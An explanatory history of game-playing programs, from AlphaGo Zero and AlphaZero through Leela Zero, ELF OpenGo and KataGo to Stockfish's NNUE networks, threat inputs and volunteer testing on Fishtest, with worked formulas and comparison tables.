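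AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, 4–1, in March 2016. Plaat writes that experts had expected programs to need at least ten more years to reach grandmaster level. AlphaGo used 176 GPUs, graphics processors that also run neural networks well, to play Fan. It played Lee on 48 TPUs, chips Google had designed for neural networks. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee as Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

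### Training on the search's own results

In October 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It described AlphaGo Zero, a much simpler and stronger program trained without any human games. A single network gave both a probability for each move and a value for the position, and the search did not play simulated games to the end.

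The program still used Monte Carlo tree search, with the network guiding it. At each position in the tree, the search picks the move with the highest

*Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *Q* is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. *P* is the probability the network gave the move, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *N* is the total number of tries for all moves in the position. The constant *c* sets how much the search explores. The bonus is proportional to the network's probability, whereas UCT gave the same bonus to two moves with equal numbers of tries.

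Suppose the search has tried move A 80 times and move B 20 times, and *c* is 1.5:

- A has an average value of 0.20 and a probability of 0.6. Its score is 0.20 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 10/81 = 0.31.
- B has an average value of 0.10 and a probability of 0.4. Its score is 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.4 × 10/21 = 0.39, so the search tries B.
- If the network had given B a probability of only 0.04, B's score would be 0.13, and the search would stay with A.

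Training repeats a loop:

1. The program plays games against itself and searches 1,600 times before each move.
2. For every position, it stores the share of the search that each move received, and later the winner of the game.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's shares and its value moves closer to the actual result.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next round of games.

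The loop works because a search usually chooses better moves than the network does without searching. As the network learns to predict the search's results, the next search starts from a better guess. The final scores keep the process tied to the rules of Go, which determine the winner of each finished game.

For each position, the training error is

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* · ln *p*

plus a small penalty that keeps the network's weights from growing too large. Here *v* is the predicted result, *z* the actual one, *p* the network's probability for a move and *π* the search's share. Suppose the network gave move A 20 percent and move B 80 percent, but the search spent 70 percent of its tries on A. The second part of the error is then 1.19. It would fall to its minimum, 0.61, if the network also gave A 70 percent.

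After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100–0. DeepMind then trained a network twice as deep for 40 days, on 29 million games. Silver and colleagues rated the programs in an internal tournament:

| Program | Hardware for play | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
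| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | not listed | 3,055 |

These ratings come mostly from related programs playing each other, so the gaps are probably too large.

AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017 and later beat Ke Jie, then the world number one. It used the same network design and training loop as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept AlphaGo Lee's hand-made inputs and simulated games. Most of the improvement from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero, 1,119 of 1,446 Elo points, therefore came before DeepMind removed the human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero still won 89 of 100 games against Master, so learning without human games did not make it weaker.

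Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, gave most of the credit to the new algorithm, but the network's design also mattered. In tests on the same training data, using a residual network, a type of deep network from image recognition, added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added about another 600. A network of the same design trained on human games predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

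### What DeepMind inherited

Most of the components DeepMind used already existed. Coulom, Kocsis and Szepesvári developed the tree search, and in 2011 Christopher Rosin published the formula that adds a prior probability to the search. Microsoft researchers developed residual networks. Two earlier Go programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, learned evaluation functions from self-play, but neither got beyond weak amateur level.

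Chess programmers had also tried self-play learning. Matthew Lai's Giraffe, a 2015 master's project at Imperial College London, used a neural network and played at about international master level. Lai then joined DeepMind and co-authored the AlphaZero paper.

DeepMind contributed a value network that could evaluate Go positions well enough to beat professionals, a training loop that kept improving the program without human examples, and the engineering and computing power to run that loop at full scale. But researchers at University College London independently invented the same loop.

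Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called their method Expert Iteration. Tree search is the expert, and a neural network is the apprentice that learns to imitate it. The apprentice then guides the next search, which makes the expert stronger. They used the method to train a program to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.

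On a 9×9 board, their program won 75.3 percent of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former Computer Olympiad champion, when both ran 10,000 search iterations per move. It still won 59.3 percent when MoHex ran ten times as many. MoHex 2.0, which they could not test against, was about 250 Elo points stronger than version 1.0 on a larger board.

Anthony and colleagues published their first version, which had only a policy network, after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before it appeared. They had developed their value networks by then but published them later. They estimated that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation in training. The Alan Turing Institute funded their work through a British research grant, and they also had Amazon cloud credits. Developing the idea did not take Google's budget or staff, but reaching a superhuman level in full-size Go took far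 more computation than the university group had.

### AlphaZero and Stockfish

In December 2017 DeepMind extended the method to chess and shogi with a program called AlphaZero (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). AlphaZero allowed for draws and did not rely on the symmetries of the Go board. AlphaGo Zero had adopted a new network for self-play only if it won at least 55 percent of its games against the old one, but AlphaZero updated a single network continuously. DeepMind used almost the same settings for all three games and trained a separate network for each.

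AlphaZero's training used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 64 newer ones to adjust the network. It overtook Stockfish after a widely publicized four hours, in which the 5,000 chips did as much work as one chip would in about 2.3 years. The full chess run took nine hours and 44 million games.

The team then played 100 games against the leading program in each game, at one minute per move:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
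|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero scored 64 percent against Stockfish, a lead of about 100 Elo points. It searched 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish searched 70 million.

Programs using Monte Carlo tree search had played chess poorly before AlphaZero. Silver and colleagues suggested that the method worked in AlphaZero because it averages a neural network's evaluations over many positions, so errors tend to cancel out. Alpha-beta search looks for the best score, so when the network badly misjudges a position, as it sometimes does, the search can carry that mistake back to the move it chooses.

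Chess programmers doubted that the match was fair. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected publicly to the settings. The final version of the paper, which *Science* published in December 2018, described a new match that met most of the objections:

| Objection | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish could not save time for difficult positions | one minute for every move | three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
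| Its transposition table was too small | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| It used more search threads than its developers had tested properly | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 processor cores |
| It had no endgame tables | none listed | endgame tables |
| It had no opening book | none listed | an extra match with a strong book |
| It was a year old | Stockfish 8 | Stockfish 8, with an extra match against a 2018 development version |

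Stockfish's 1 GB transposition table was a serious handicap. It held about 100 million entries, and Stockfish searched 70 million positions a second, so it could fill the table within seconds and then had to overwrite earlier results for the rest of the minute.

AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games in the new main match, lost six and drew 839. That is a score of 57.5 percent and a lead of about 52 Elo points, roughly half its lead in the first match. Stockfish's better settings may explain only part of the drop, because longer games also produce more draws, which shrink the lead. AlphaZero also won the extra matches.

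The hardware comparison was harder to settle because AlphaZero used four TPUs and Stockfish ran on ordinary processors, which cannot run a large neural network quickly. No single machine would have been fair to both. DeepMind showed that AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time. But it released neither the program nor the trained network, so outsiders could not repeat the match and could only test the method by rebuilding it.

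### Volunteers' graphics cards

Few people had tried to rebuild the original AlphaGo. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) attributes this to the difficulty of getting enough expert games, which AlphaGo Zero did not need. That is probably only part of the reason, because several university groups had already trained networks on large collections of expert games. AlphaGo Zero was also much simpler to copy because it used one network, one kind of search and one training loop.

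Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer who had already written a Go program called Leela, started the open-source program Leela Zero within weeks of the AlphaGo Zero paper. According to its documentation, repeating DeepMind's training on ordinary hardware would take about 1,700 years, so Pascutto asked volunteers to share the work.

Self-play is easy to divide because each game is independent. It is also the expensive part. AlphaZero used 5,000 chips to play games and 64 to train the network on them, and Facebook later used 2,000 and eight. In Leela Zero, the work went like this:

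1. A volunteer's computer downloaded the current network.
2. Its graphics card played games against itself with that network, searching before each move.
3. The computer uploaded the moves, the search's shares and the results.
4. A central machine trained a new network on the games from all the volunteers.
5. Volunteers' computers played test games between the new network and the old one, and the project adopted the new one if it won clearly enough.

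The uploads are small enough for an ordinary internet connection. According to Anthony and colleagues, the result of a whole search in Hex fits in well under a kilobyte. Splitting a single search between home computers, however, would be hard because they would constantly have to exchange results.

*Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) notes that using donated GPU time worked in chess as well as Go. Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer who had written Fishtest, started Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) from Pascutto's code in early 2018. *MiniZero* (2023) credits Lc0 to Linscott, two other developers and GitHub contributors. In May 2019, 17 months after the AlphaZero preprint, Lc0 beat Stockfish 53½–46½ in the final of TCEC, the online engine competition. That was better evidence for the method than either of DeepMind's matches, because an independent organiser ran the event and anyone could download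 both programs.

### Facebook's version

Facebook funded its own reconstruction of AlphaGo Zero. Tian and Zitnick (2018), in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, wrote that the work had started earlier that year. Facebook released the code and a trained network on 2 May 2018, six and a half months after DeepMind's paper. The program had beaten four of the world's top 30 players 14–0. Facebook's first announcement also reported a 200–0 win over Leela Zero, but the Leela Zero team found that their program had received less thinking time than Facebook intended. Facebook replayed the match with equal time and won 198–2.

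ELF OpenGo won all 20 games against professionals, who had unlimited time, while it used a single GPU and less than 50 seconds per move. Yuandong Tian and colleagues had changed the code while training the version that played these games, so nobody could reproduce it exactly. They trained another network from scratch, and Facebook (2019) released that network along with the program's analysis of 87,000 professional games.

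Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, showed how much a rebuilder had to work out without DeepMind's code. DeepMind's papers did not give the constant *c* in the search formula, which controls how much the search explores. They also left out several other details, such as how AlphaZero turned the search's tries into training targets late in a game. Tian and colleagues tried 0.5, 1.5 and 5 for *c* in short training runs, and 1.5 was clearly the best. They could not work out how much computing AlphaGo Zero's training had used because DeepMind had not said how many machines played the games.

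Their experiments also revealed weaknesses that a win record would not show. ELF OpenGo never fully mastered ladders, long forced capturing sequences that human beginners learn early. Its strength rose and fell during training. Self-play ratings exaggerated its progress, and more frequent comparisons with its predecessor exaggerated it further.

Leela Zero then used the networks released by Facebook's ELF project to generate some of its training games, and its later networks became much stronger than ELF's. Volunteers supplied most of Leela Zero's computing, but part of its improvement came from computing that Facebook paid for.

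Others rebuilt the method too. In early 2019, Tian and colleagues listed open-source versions from Tencent, a Chinese technology company, from a programmer named Yamaguchi and from the MiniGo team. They also listed several private programs, including Tencent's FineArt.

### How KataGo cut the cost

The cheapest of the well-known reconstructions came from one person. David Wu worked at Jane Street, a trading firm, and released KataGo in early 2019. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, compares the amounts of computing:

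| Run | Chips generating games | Time | Total | Self-play games | Paid for by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, Go, 2017 preprint | 5,000 TPUs | 34 hours | 19 TPU-years | 21 million | Google |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs | 13–14 days | 74 GPU-years | about 20 million | Facebook |
| KataGo | 26–27 GPUs on average | 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years | 4.2 million | Jane Street |

The total for the preprint is the number of chips multiplied by the time they ran. Wu estimates that the main Go run in the 2018 paper took more, about 41 TPU-years. The ELF team estimated that one of its GPUs played training games about half as fast as a TPU, so its 74 GPU-years equal about 37 TPU-years. Facebook therefore used about as much computing as DeepMind. KataGo used about a fiftieth of Facebook's computing and won between 60 and 64 percent of its games against ELF in three 400-game matches. Jane Street supported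 KataGo's early training runs, according to the project page.

Wu compared the programs by estimating how much computation each had used in self-play, a measure he called crude. He could not repeat Facebook's run on his own equipment. Leela Zero had trained for years with larger networks, and he estimated that KataGo was at least ten times as efficient.

KataGo, like Leela Zero, starts training with a small network and replaces it with larger ones as training goes on. Computation grows with the number of layers and with the square of their width, measured in channels. KataGo's first network had six blocks of layers with 96 channels and its last had 20 blocks with 256, so an evaluation by the first took about a twenty-fourth as much computation. Starting small saves time early in training, when the program still plays badly.

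Wu then tested his other changes by removing them one at a time in training runs of about two days. The table shows how much longer training took to reach the same strength without each change.

| Change | Extra training time without it |
|---|---|
| Mixing short and long searches | 1.37 times |
| Forcing the search to try unusual moves, then removing the forced tries from the training data | 1.25 times |
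| Giving the network information about the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Predicting who will own each point, and the final score | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and rules | 1.55 times |

KataGo mixed short and long searches to make better use of its training computation. The value output learns from the result of each game, so it needs many games, while the policy output learns from the search, so it needs long searches. AlphaZero compromised by using 800 simulations for every move. KataGo at first used 600 simulations on a quarter of the moves and 100 on the rest, an average of 225, and trained only on positions with a long search. With the same computation, it could play 2.7 times as many games as it would using 600 simulations on every move, and still get two-thirds as many well-searched positions.

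**Forcing unusual moves.** AlphaZero adds random noise to the network's probabilities so that the search tries moves it would otherwise ignore. But a good move can look bad after one try, and the search then drops it. KataGo gives each such move a minimum number of tries. Most of these moves are bad, so KataGo subtracts the extra tries before training unless the move turned out well. Otherwise the network would learn to recommend moves that the program had only been testing.

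In a convolutional network, distant parts of the board affect each other only after many layers. KataGo calculates averages and maximums over the whole board at several stages and passes them to every point. This helps in a ko fight, where a threat in one corner can decide a capture in another.

KataGo's network learns to predict the opponent's next move and which side will own each of the 361 points, as well as who will win. A single result per game gives the network very little information about where it went wrong. With the ownership predictions, training can correct its judgement in the area it misread. Predicting the opponent's next move gives it more to learn from each search. KataGo never uses these extra predictions to choose moves.

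Neither idea was entirely new. Tian and Yan Zhu had trained Facebook's earlier program Darkforest to predict future moves, and the Taiwanese program CGI had predicted ownership and scores, but both programs had learned from existing games. Wu's contribution was to use the ideas in self-play training and measure how much they helped.

The six factors multiply to about 9, well short of 50. Wu thought that some changes would have helped more in a longer run, and that differences in engineering explained part of the remaining gap. His general improvements account for a factor of about 3.6, and the ones specific to Go for about 2.6. The Go-specific changes moved away from AlphaZero's aim of using as little knowledge of the game as possible. They suited Wu because he only wanted a strong Go program that he could afford to train, while DeepMind wanted one method for several games.

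KataGo's code and networks were public, and Wu reported that several people had already trained programs from scratch to a strong amateur level within days, each on a single GPU. In a little over a year, the hardware needed to train a superhuman Go program had fallen from a large company's data centre to a few dozen GPUs.

### Since the first reconstructions

Wu opened KataGo's training to volunteers in late 2020, with a system much like Leela Zero's. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the training of the newer networks at over 15,000 GPU-days, compared with 513 for the first run. That is about 41 GPU-years, more than half as much as ELF OpenGo's run, but KataGo's method was more efficient and produced a much stronger program.

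The same research showed that a program can be strong in ordinary games and still have blind spots. The researchers chose KataGo because it was the strongest public Go program, then trained an opponent to beat it. The opponent won most of its games by steering KataGo into positions that it misjudged, although human amateurs could beat the opponent easily. KataGo had not learned to handle those positions because they had rarely come up in self-play. Volunteers could generate millions more games without fixing the problem unless the project also added such positions to the training data.

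Lc0's early networks were convolutional, like AlphaZero's, but from 2022 its developers moved to transformers, the design behind modern language models. In a transformer, each square can draw on information from every other square in a single layer, while a convolutional network has to pass information across the board over several layers. Transformers suit chess because a bishop on one side of the board can attack a piece on the other.

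In early 2024 the Lc0 team reported that its best transformer was nearly 300 Elo points stronger than its best convolutional network when both played without search. The transformer was also smaller and needed less computation. The two networks are related, and search usually narrows such gaps, but the volunteers had clearly gone beyond the design DeepMind published.

*Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues, 2025) still described Lc0 as AlphaZero's open-source counterpart, although by then Lc0 no longer used AlphaZero's network design. Lc0's networks helped train Stockfish 19.

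## Where did the neural network in today's chess engines come from?

The strongest chess engines use two kinds of neural network. Lc0's networks are large, need a graphics card and descend from DeepMind's work. Stockfish's are small enough to run on an ordinary processor (CPU), and their design came from Yu Nasu, a Japanese shogi programmer.

### Nasu's network for shogi

By 2018 nearly all the top shogi programs used Bonanza's kind of evaluation function, a sum of learned weights that a program can update with little computation after each move. Each combination of pieces adds the same amount to the sum, whatever else is on the board. Nasu (2018) pointed out in *EUNN* that such a function therefore cannot directly express that an arrangement of pieces helps in one situation and is useless in another.

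A neural network can express this. Convolutional networks had worked in Go, but they needed graphics cards, which are fast only when they process many positions together. The only shogi program Nasu knew of that used such a network and matched the best programs was AlphaZero, which ran on Google's own chips. He designed a network that a CPU could run on one position at a time and called it NNUE, from "efficiently updatable neural network" with the initials reversed.

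Each input to the network represents a player's own king on a particular square paired with one other piece on another square. The input is 1 if the position contains that pair and 0 if not. Nasu named the scheme HalfKP because it covers only half of the possible king-piece pairs, omitting those with the enemy king. To make up for this, the network receives two sets of inputs, one from each player's side of the board.

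In chess, the king can stand on any of 64 squares, and so can each of the ten other kinds of piece, five per side. That makes 640 possibilities for each king square, plus one unused input, for a total of 64 × 641 = 41,024 inputs for each player. At most 30 of these are 1 in any position, because only 30 pieces are not kings.

The network has four layers of weights:

| Layer | Shogi, 2018 | Chess, 2020 |
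|---|---|---|
| First (once for each player) | 125,388 inputs to 256 numbers | 41,024 inputs to 256 numbers |
| Second | 512 to 32 | 512 to 32 |
| Third | 32 to 32 | 32 to 32 |
| Fourth | 32 to 1 score | 32 to 1 score |

Every input has its own column of 256 weights, and the first layer adds up the columns of the inputs that are 1. The program then puts the two players' results side by side, starting with the player whose turn it is, so that the network can take the turn into account. In the chess version, the first layer holds about 10.5 million weights, and the other three layers together hold about 17,400.

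Between layers, the program replaces negative numbers with zero and caps the rest at a fixed maximum, which lets the network do what a plain sum cannot. Suppose one of the 256 numbers starts at −1 and two inputs each add 1 to it. The result is −1 with neither input, 0 with one, and 1 with both. After the −1 is replaced with zero, the number is positive only when both inputs are present, so a later layer can give a bonus for the pair and nothing for either input alone.

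### What one move costs

Suppose White opens by moving the pawn from e2 to e4. The 256 numbers for White's side are the sum of 30 columns. The move changes two inputs. The input for "own king on e1, own pawn on e2" goes from 1 to 0, and the input for "own king on e1, own pawn on e4" goes from 0 to 1. The program subtracts the first input's column from the old sum and adds the second input's column. If the first of the 256 numbers was 40, and the two columns hold 7 and 12 in that place, the new number is 40 − 7 + 12 = 45.

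The three ways of getting the same 256 numbers differ greatly in cost:

- Multiplying every input by its weights takes 41,024 × 256, or about 10.5 million, multiplications, nearly all of them by zero.
- Adding the 30 columns afresh takes 30 × 256 = 7,680 additions.
- Changing two columns takes 2 × 256 = 512 additions and subtractions.

The program does the same for Black's side, where the pawn counts as an enemy piece. A capture changes three columns because the captured piece also disappears. King moves take the most computation, as cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) explains. The king's square is part of every pair on its own side, so the program has to recompute that player's sum from up to 30 columns.

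The later layers cannot use this shortcut, because their inputs can all change with every move. Nasu kept these layers small and stored their weights as 8-bit integers. A modern CPU can multiply 32 of these with one instruction, so 17,400 multiplications take about 550 instructions. He chose the layer sizes so that a shogi program would search about as many positions per second as it had with the old sum.

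All this suits alpha-beta search, which examines positions one after another and often uses the score of one to decide whether the next needs a score. To keep a graphics card busy, an engine would have to send it many positions at once, including ones that alpha-beta search would have skipped. Sending them one by one would also be inefficient, because the delay in communicating with the card is too long for such a small network. Neighbouring positions in the search also differ by a single move, which the running sum handles best.

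Nasu had predecessors. Tomoyuki Kaneko and three colleagues had proposed scoring relations between pieces in 2003, before Hoki's method of learning the weights. Nasu described his way of updating the running sum as the one that programs like Bonanza used, extended from one number to a list. Another shogi program had tried making piece values depend on king safety. Nasu contributed a neural network with several layers that was as fast as the simple sums.

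Nasu's paper reported no experiments. It accompanied his team's entry in the 2018 computer shogi championship, and he referred readers to the tournament for evidence of strength. YaneuraOu won the championship a year later with an evaluation function of Nasu's type, and a team that included Nasu came third. He gave his affiliation as the Ziosoft Computer Shogi Club, which has a company's name. But the Japanese word for "club" in that name usually means a hobby group, so he was probably a hobbyist in the sense used here.

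### From Stockfish to shogi and back

Stockfish had already influenced YaneuraOu, Motohiro Isozaki's open-source shogi engine, in which NNUE was developed. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *YaneuraOu*, the engine uses a version of Stockfish's search and can run with other people's evaluation functions. Isozaki wrote in YaneuraOu's *Stockfish NNUE* (2020) that shogi developers had borrowed ideas from Stockfish for about five years and given almost nothing back. Stockfish's search worked well in shogi because the game is similar to chess, but its evaluation function did not suit shogi, so shogi programmers developed their own.

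Nasu wrote his code on top of YaneuraOu, whose search descends from Stockfish's, and announced that he would publish it for others to extend. Because the code was already designed to work with such a search, it was probably easier to add to Stockfish. In June 2019 Isozaki predicted that NNUE would make Stockfish 100 to 200 points stronger. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish NNUE* calls this an "unbelievable prediction".

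Hisayori Noda, who belonged to the same shogi team as Nasu, put NNUE into Stockfish 10 that year as a proof of concept and to give something back. Few chess programmers noticed until the following spring, when Henk Drost asked Noda for the program. Noda released it with instructions, and on 31 May 2020 Drost announced it on a chess programmers' forum, in *Stockfish NNUE*, and invited others to train networks. The included network had been through only one round of training, and the combined program was still weaker than Stockfish.

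Noda's instructions, which Desevac (2020), in *Stockfish NN release (NNUE)*, copied to a German forum, let anybody with a good PC take part:

1. Stockfish generates 10 million positions and scores each by searching eight plies with its hand-written evaluation function.
2. The trainer starts with random weights and adjusts the network until it predicts those scores well.
3. The new network replaces the hand-written function, the engine generates a new set of positions with it, and training continues on those.

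The method works for much the same reason as AlphaGo Zero's training loop. Noda suggested about 300 million positions per round for a full HalfKP network. A few people could make a strong network within days, whereas Lc0 had needed many volunteers and their graphics cards.

### The merge in August 2020

The evidence was not clear at first. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* describes a 600-game tournament that Chess.com ran between Lc0, Stockfish 11 and Stockfish with NNUE. Lc0 won three more games than it lost, Stockfish with NNUE scored exactly half the points, and Stockfish 11 lost three more games than it won, differences too small to rank the three.

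In a larger test on Fishtest, with 60,000 games at ten seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move, the NNUE version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a lead of 93 Elo points over the hand-written evaluation. In 40,000 longer games with eight search threads per side, it led by 89. Stockfish's developers merged the code on 6 August 2020 and estimated the gain at more than 80 points, though the amount depends on the hardware. Tests between versions of the same engine tend to overstate gains, but these two versions differed mainly in how they evaluated positions, so the cause of the improvement is unusually clear.

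NNUE roughly halved Stockfish's speed, from about 100 million positions a second to 50 million, according to cp4space, so the better evaluation had to make up for a shallower search. Stockfish still searched more than a thousand times as many positions as Lc0, which searched about 40,000 a second.

Stockfish's announcement credited Noda, Nasu and Isozaki with NNUE and its first port, and named 12 other contributors to the patch. Two more volunteers had supplied the first networks. Parts of the code came from shogi. The unused 641st input is left over from shogi's captured pieces, and Noda explained that its name, BONA_PIECE_ZERO, refers to Bonanza. The program also rotated the board 180 degrees to show it from Black's side, which suits shogi. In chess, the two sides start as mirror images, so rotating the board puts Black's king on the square where White's queen starts. The network still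 played very well. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Stockfish 14 switched to mirroring the board and also counted the kings as pieces.

Most chess programmers learned the design from code and forum explanations. Nasu's paper was in Japanese, and according to the wiki, Dominik Klein's English translation dates from January 2021, five months after the merge.

Stockfish phased out its old evaluation function gradually. Later in August 2020, it began using NNUE only when material was fairly even and the old function, which was faster, in other positions. This change gained about 20 Elo points. That month, Isozaki recommended a broader version of the idea in YaneuraOu's *3 technologies in shogi AI that could be used for chess AI*, with separate evaluation functions for different phases of the game or different sizes of advantage. Stockfish deleted the old function in August 2023, when it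 was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. The first release without it, Stockfish 16.1, added a second, smaller network for positions that were easy to judge.

Other engines adopted NNUE within months. *Evolution of a Chess Fish* lists Scorpio, RubiChess and Dragon, the successor to Komodo. It says other developers had given up trying to catch up with Stockfish and Lc0 because the two were so far ahead, and it expresses hope that NNUE would make tournaments competitive again.

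Some programmers wrote their own versions. The programmer who had built one for the engine Ethereal compared several sets of inputs in an answer on Chess Stack Exchange. Halogen used 768 inputs, one for each kind of piece on each square, without the king's position. Such networks played well, but less well than those that paired each piece with the king. He thought that the pairs let a network store more knowledge without extra computation per move, since a move changes the same number of columns. Seer also included the enemy king.

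Later engine developers could also share tools. Many of the strongest engines use Bullet, an open-source training library, so their developers do not need to write their own training code.

### Learning from Lc0

A network can learn only from scored positions. cp4space estimated that producing the training data took orders of magnitude more computation than training, because every score comes from a search with thousands of evaluations. Lc0's volunteers had already done this computation for a huge collection of positions, and the project published its data under an open licence so that anyone could use it.

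The Stockfish and Lc0 teams announced early in 2021 that they would work together on open tools and data, but they made no formal arrangement. According to the Leela Chess Zero blog, one of Lc0's developers then thought of training an NNUE network on Lc0's data while looking for an April Fools' prank. In June, Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) reported that Stockfish had adopted a network trained on this data. The announcement of Stockfish 14 described the collaboration as one of two major steps behind that release.

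Training makes a small, fast network imitate a large, slow one. Suppose a bishop looks active but will soon be trapped. Stockfish's small network scores the position at +0.6 pawns for the side with the bishop, while Lc0 scores it at −0.4. Training adjusts the small network's weights to move its scores for this position and similar ones towards −0.4. The small network cannot hold everything the large one has learned. But Lc0's network only has to score each position once, before training, and Stockfish can then run the small network millions of times a second.

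This work underlies both of Stockfish's major releases in 2026:

| Release | Gain over the previous version | Positions scored by Lc0 | Other main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 18, January | up to 46 Elo | over 100 billion | threat inputs, better search |
| Stockfish 19, September | up to 44 Elo | hundreds of billions | pawn-pair inputs, new training techniques, second network removed |

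Positions from different sources carry scores from engines of different strength. Rescoring all of version 19's training positions with a strong Lc0 network made the scores consistent. The team also imitated the engine's rounding during training, because Stockfish stores its weights as small whole numbers and a network trained without this step loses some accuracy when the engine rounds its weights.

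The release notes do not give a separate gain for each change, so it is unclear how many points came from Lc0's data. The origin of the knowledge is easier to trace. Lc0's volunteers used DeepMind's published method to generate the data, which then went into training a network of the type Nasu had designed for shogi.

### Threat inputs

Nasu's inputs record where the pieces stand but not what they attack. The network has to compute the attacks from these positions, and a network with small later layers can only approximate them. In 2025 chess programmers added the attacks to the inputs.

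A threat input stands for a pair of pieces, the second of which stands on a square that the first attacks. It covers defence as well, since a piece can "attack" a square occupied by its own side. Suppose a game begins with both sides moving their king's pawns two squares, and White then moves the knight from g1 to f3. Two of the older inputs change for each player. Seven threat pairs change too:

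- The knight now attacks Black's pawn on e5 and protects White's pawns on d2 and h2.
- White's queen and g-pawn now protect the knight.
- The rook on h1 stops protecting the knight and starts protecting the bishop on f1.

Counting the knight and its own king gives an eighth pair. The program can still keep a running sum, but it has more columns to change. Pohl (2025), in *Stockfish TI is coming*, put the slowdown at 20 to 25 percent compared with a network of the same size without threat inputs. The better evaluation made up for this in Stockfish's tests, most clearly in longer games and on ARM processors, the type found in most phones.

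Stockfish added threat inputs on 12 November 2025. The text of that change, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025), credits three smaller engines, in this order:

1. **Monty**, in what the text calls the "initial threat input" patch. Two later patches corrected how the program told the colours apart and stored the weights in 8 bits.
2. **Yukari**, which added threat inputs to its main code.
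3. **PlentyChess**, which did the same and then also moved to 8-bit weights.

The text explicitly puts Monty first but gives no dates for the other two, so their order is inferred from the list. Chris Bao, who uses the name sscg13, wrote the Stockfish change, and Joost VandeVondele trained its network. The text names VandeVondele and nine others, including the developer of PlentyChess, as co-authors. It describes more than half a year of work and a discussion of over 11,000 messages.

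Monty was an unusual place for the idea to begin because it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which NNUE engines generally avoid. Engines that use this search evaluate fewer positions and can spend more time on each, so the extra computation for threat inputs may have mattered less there. Monty also has its own shared testing site, and since 2024 its developers have trained its networks entirely on its own games, starting from an engine that only counted material.

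Yukari was a much weaker engine than Stockfish. Its developer estimated its rating on the CCRL scale at about 2825 in December 2024 and 3550 in November 2025. Threat inputs were one of several changes that contributed to this gain. Yukari's documentation thanks other programmers for debugging its code, guiding its NNUE work and generating training data, and its rise shows how much a small engine could gain from shared knowledge.

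Shogi programmers had tried something similar years earlier. Isozaki wrote in June 2020 that they had built NNUE variants whose inputs included the squares that pieces attacked, and he advised chess developers who wanted the strongest engine to look into them. YaneuraOu had a library for updating long-range attacks after each move, but Isozaki warned that moving it to Stockfish might be difficult. The chess programmers did not credit any shogi program in the Stockfish change, so they may have reached the idea independently.

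Network size may explain part of the five-year delay. In the forum thread *Threat inputs and engine eval stability* (2026), Bao noted that threat inputs slow an engine by a fixed amount, so they are worth using only with a large network, which also takes longer to train. Stockfish's 2020 network was small, with 256 numbers in each running sum, so the same overhead would have reduced its speed by a larger percentage.

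Stockfish's developers have kept refining the design. The day after the merge, a contributor sped up the calculation of threats, which made the whole engine about five percent faster. In February 2026 Bao removed the pairs in which a piece attacks a king, which saved 13 megabytes and nearly one column change per move without weakening the engine, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026). Stockfish 19 then added inputs for pairs of pawns.

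## What does shared testing do for a volunteer project?

Threat inputs made Stockfish about two Elo points stronger in fast games, a gain too small to notice by watching the program play. The developers detected it by playing 63,424 games on volunteers' computers through Fishtest.

Before 2013 Marco Costalba ran Stockfish's tests on his own machines. In *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing*, the programmer lucasart called testing "a real bottleneck". Gary Linscott then wrote Fishtest, which spreads the games over many computers. Soon after the trial version appeared, it had played over 400,000 games, with up to six computers testing at once. Costalba saw Fishtest as the third step in opening up the project, after the licence opened the source code and GitHub opened the daily changes to it. Now anyone could see and run the tests.

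### How a change gets in

Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest* and Stockfish's *Creating my first test* describe the procedure:

1. A developer changes the code and submits a test, with one idea per test.
2. Volunteers' computers download the current version and the changed one, compile both, and play them against each other.
3. The server adds up the results and stops the test when the evidence is strong enough.
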